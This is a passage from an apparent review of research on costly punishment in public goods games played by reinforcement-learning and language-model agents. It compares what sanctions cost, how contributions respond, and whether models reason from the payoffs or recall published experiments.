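| Classifier norm model | It is only time, and a bonus offsets it | Rewards after losses to punishment, without the bonus |
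| Envy | The agent pays it to reduce its envy | All rewards, after fees and fines, without the envy |
| Planner | The planner pays a very small charge | Rewards from the original game |
| Adaptive punishment | The agent pays it, but a rule decides when | Rewards from the original game |

A score that leaves out sanction costs can show that agents learned to cooperate, but not how many points they lost to sanctions along the way, which may be a large number. If all five agents in the public goods game of Tang and colleagues defect and punish one another in full, they destroy 28 points in a round, while full cooperation earns them 10. Recovering the losses from a hundred such rounds early in training would take 280 rounds of full cooperation, but a curve of environment rewards would show only that the agents had earned nothing yet.

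The omission also affects a test of the adaptive rule itself. Tang and colleagues compared their full method with a version that punished every defection, whether or not punishment was working:

| Collective environment reward | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunting | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Always punishing defection | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

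The two versions score almost the same, because the adaptive rule has little effect once agents have learned to avoid punishment. But the rule is meant to save fees and fines, and this score would not show any saving. The tests against opponents that never cooperate give better evidence. In those tests, the full method punished less and less often, while the other version kept punishing. The results show how often agents punished, but not how many points they saved.

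Even a complete score can't show whether punishment is efficient unless agents that can punish are compared with agents that can't. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Vinitsky and colleagues makes this comparison, because their ordinary learners had the same beams as their modified agents. Köster and colleagues come closest with their condition without taboos, where agents had a beam but could earn no bounty and quickly learned not to use it. Running each environment without a beam would provide the baseline.

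## Language-model agents offered costly punishment

A language model's instructions usually state the fee and the fine, so the model can work out in the first round what a punishment would do, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to find out by punishing. The game's payoffs don't change the language model's weights, so the fee can't gradually train it to stop punishing. If punishing wastes tokens, the only evidence is in the record of earlier rounds, and nothing carries over to the next game. The fee matters only if the model takes it into account when it reasons, which depends on its earlier training and on any goal in its instructions.

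### What models spend on punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a 15-round public goods game, with instructions that set no goal. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which let members punish and reward one another. Each agent then divided 20 tokens between itself and its group's project, which produced 1.6 tokens for every token contributed and shared them among the members. Every agent received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or, in the group with sanctions, spend on rewards and punishment. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from another member. Each agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed fully.

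The experiments ran between January and March 2025, so the results describe models available then. Fees and fines are deducted from the reported payoffs but not from the contributions. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Without sanctions, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for any shortfall from that amount.

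| Model | Contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Net payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
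| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The first four models cooperated throughout. The other five, which reason at length before answering, contributed less, but only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode in most rounds. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half its tokens.

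Llama contributed the most, but GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly punished. Llama's payoffs varied widely over its five runs, so the earnings ranking is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's contributions added 8.9 tokens per agent per round, and punishment destroyed 7.5 of them. In the only run of o3-mini at high reasoning, punishment destroyed more than contributions added, so the agents ended up poorer than if they had all kept their tokens.

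The punisher's fee is 1 of the 4 tokens that each unit of punishment destroys, so fees made up a quarter of these losses. They ranged from about 0.04 tokens per agent per round for GPT-4o to 2.6 for o3-mini at high reasoning. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach that inspired the design made 1.66 punishments for every reward. Llama's ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.06. If that ratio counts tokens, each Llama agent spent about 18 tokens a round on rewards and about one on punishment. The rewards only transferred tokens within the group, while the punishment reduced the group's total.

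Punished agents could also leave. One o1-mini agent contributed 10 tokens in the first round, and other members punished it so heavily that it lost about 11 tokens overall. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. When free riders can switch groups, punishment may only drive them away rather than make them contribute.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tripled the fee while keeping the fine at 3. Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.5, while o1-mini's fell from 5.4 to 3.3. o1-mini's drop may be due to chance, because the researchers ran this variation only once and its contributions varied greatly between runs. Its average fell even further, to 1.4, when the project's multiplier rose to 2.5, which should have made contributing more attractive.

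Other experiments do give agents a selfish goal. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) told 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents to maximise their own utility in a market. Each agent produced one good and needed two others, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. In one version, agents could punish anonymously by spending 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another agent. Over the first 50 rounds, the average agent accumulated 189 units of utility in this version and 318 when agents could only communicate. Ng and Shen then added programmed cheats, reaching 16 by round 151. After 200 rounds the totals were 685 and 1,209, and costly punishment had produced the lowest utility of the eight arrangements tested. The highest, 1,556, came from a free mediator that carried out trades so that neither side could cheat.

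These totals subtract fees and fines. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on agents that left the punishing to others, but unused punishment incurs no fees or fines, so this free riding can't explain why utility fell so far below the version without sanctions. If punishment caused the whole gap in the first 50 rounds, each agent bought about 0.65 units of it per round, before there were any programmed cheats to punish. Agents may also have traded less, or the gap may be partly chance, since Ng and Shen ran each version only once.

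### Whether contributions rise when agents can punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues always gave agents the option of joining a group with sanctions, so their experiment has no game without punishment for comparison. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made that comparison with Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The agents played ten rounds of the four-player token game, with a fee of 1 and a fine of 3. At all six model sizes, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In comparable experiments with people, they were about 12 tokens higher with punishment.

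Teo then tested whether the word "punishment" discouraged the agents from using the sanction. The instructions called it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment, while the prices stayed the same. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

| Parameters | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
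| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions were usually higher under "punishment" than under the milder words, so the harshness of the word can't explain the fall in contributions. The main comparison uses the results for "deduction". Teo concludes that the economic cost of the sanction lowered contributions.

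Teo never varied the fee, so that conclusion rests on ruling out one alternative explanation. Wording also affected contributions, though not as expected. At 14 billion parameters, contributions differed by almost 5 tokens between the "points" and "punishment" wordings, more than twice the fall in the main comparison.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts asking agents how much to contribute described the project but didn't mention that other players could punish them, so agents may not have known there was a fine to avoid. The punishment was also often misdirected. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model mainly punished low contributors. Revenge doesn't explain the misdirected punishment, because agents showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished.

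Teo reports contributions without subtracting fees or fines. Subtracting them would only make punishment look worse, because groups that could punish already earned less from the project in the final round than groups that couldn't.

Newer models respond more like people do. In *Bias Cascade* (November 2026), Zheng, Yao and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, on 30 simulations based on classic social experiments. In one of these, four agents played five rounds of a public goods game with or without costly punishment. With punishment, the share of tokens that agents contributed was about 7 percentage points higher in the first round and 35 points higher in the last. The last-round share was higher with punishment in 36 of 40 comparisons and the same in the other four.

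In one pair of games that Zheng and colleagues describe, contributions fell from 46 per cent to zero without punishment but rose from 49 to 56 per cent with it. They stayed at that level although no agent punished again after the start, which suggests that the threat worked. The reported outcome is the contribution rate, with no costs subtracted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents ended up richer. These results may differ from Teo's because of the newer models or differences in what the agents knew about the sanction.

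### Writing punishment into the rules

The agents in *Internal vs. External* could make rules for themselves. The study used GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In its public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens in each of 40 rounds, and the pool multiplied contributions by 1.5 before dividing them equally. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the poorest agent. Agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent.

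Some groups had no rules. Others proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. A third set received rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a list of rules and kept versions that scored well in trial games.

In 30 runs of deliberation, ten in the public goods game and the rest in two other environments, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. The study attributes this to a reluctance to sanction one's own members. Yet 29 of the 30 groups adopted some other penalty, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. The groups seem to have been willing to penalise members as long as no member had to pay for it. But there was no authority to collect these penalties, so compliance was voluntary. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gives language-model agents an authority of their own by adding managers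 and elections to a public goods game.

The search, by contrast, produced a rule for costly punishment. Its best set of rules for the public goods game told agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would, and spend 1 token punishing someone who had contributed less in the previous round. The search had some help from its instructions, which explained free riding and the punishment action, and from the model that evaluated the rules, which was asked whether they resisted free riding and used punishment strategically.

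The threatened punishment was large enough to deter agents from keeping their tokens. With six players, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens gains 7.5, but it would lose 9 if three punishers spent 1 token each.

The evolved rules raised earnings after costs. The study reports average wealth, after fees and fines, as a share of a theoretical maximum. The table gives these shares as tokens per player over the whole game, and includes tests that kept the evolved rules but changed the pool's multiplier. If nobody contributed or punished, the average would be 300 tokens at every multiplier.

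| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 287 | 334 | 446 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 |

The study lists spending on punishment as zero in every run, but its other figures are inconsistent with this. At a multiplier of 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so only punishment could have reduced the average from 300 to 261. The study's overall score also includes a small deduction for punishment, and the score in these runs is lower by exactly the deduction that this much punishment would produce.

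By the same calculation, punishment without rules cost each player about 30 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5, 39 at 1.0 and 48 at 0.75. The agents therefore punished most where contributing was wasteful and almost nobody did it, so they can't have been enforcing cooperation. The overseer is a likelier reason, because the poorest agent is eliminated and an agent that spends 1 token to take 3 from a rival gains 2 tokens relative to that rival.

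At the original multiplier, each player ended up 159 tokens richer under the evolved rules than with no rules. About 30 of those tokens came from the absence of punishment and the rest from higher contributions. Agents under the evolved rules contributed nearly everything and had almost nobody to punish. Either the threat of punishment deterred free riding or the agents just obeyed the instruction to contribute. The study didn't test that instruction without the punishment rule, so it can't show whether the threat added anything. At a multiplier of 0.75, the same instruction made agents waste a quarter of what they contributed.

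### Familiarity with published experiments

Public goods games are well known, and the instructions given to language models often closely follow published versions. A model might therefore reproduce people's reported behavior or textbook advice without calculating whether a punishment is worth its fee.

The older models didn't always behave like people. Those that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested preferred rewards to punishment. Without punishment, Teo's agents usually kept their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions decline. Some of the models' behaviour was closer to textbook theory. According to a GPT-4o classifier, o1-mini appealed to equilibrium reasoning in 36 per cent of its explanations of its contributions, compared with 4 per cent for the cooperative models.

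Teo found more direct signs of recall. The largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, which is consistent with the theory of repeated games. But when told it was playing the final round, it usually contributed as much as before. Teo infers that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and wasn't reasoning backward from the last round.

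Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues disguised their game as a community project. Llama's contributions hardly changed, while o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent in a single run. The disguised version kept the same numbers and payoffs, so a model could still have recognised the game.

A model that can predict a published result doesn't always reproduce it when its agents act out the experiment. Zheng and colleagues scored models from −1 (every result went against the human finding) to 1 (every result agreed with it). GLM-5.3, the best model, scored 0.85 when asked to predict the findings of the 30 experiments but only 0.45 when its agents acted them out. Giving it historical material about the studies didn't help. But punishment was among the effects the models reproduced most reliably, so recall could still have contributed to that result. The agents weren't shown the original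 papers' titles or the expected results, but they could have recognised the game from its rules.

A better test would use a game in which the familiar lesson is wrong. The public goods game with a multiplier of 0.75 comes close, because contributing makes the group poorer. GPT-OSS agents without rules contributed almost nothing in that game, but they also contributed only about a tenth of their tokens when the multiplier was 1.5. Their low contributions are therefore weak evidence that they worked out the payoffs. Varying the fee for punishing in an unfamiliar game would show more directly whether models take it into account.
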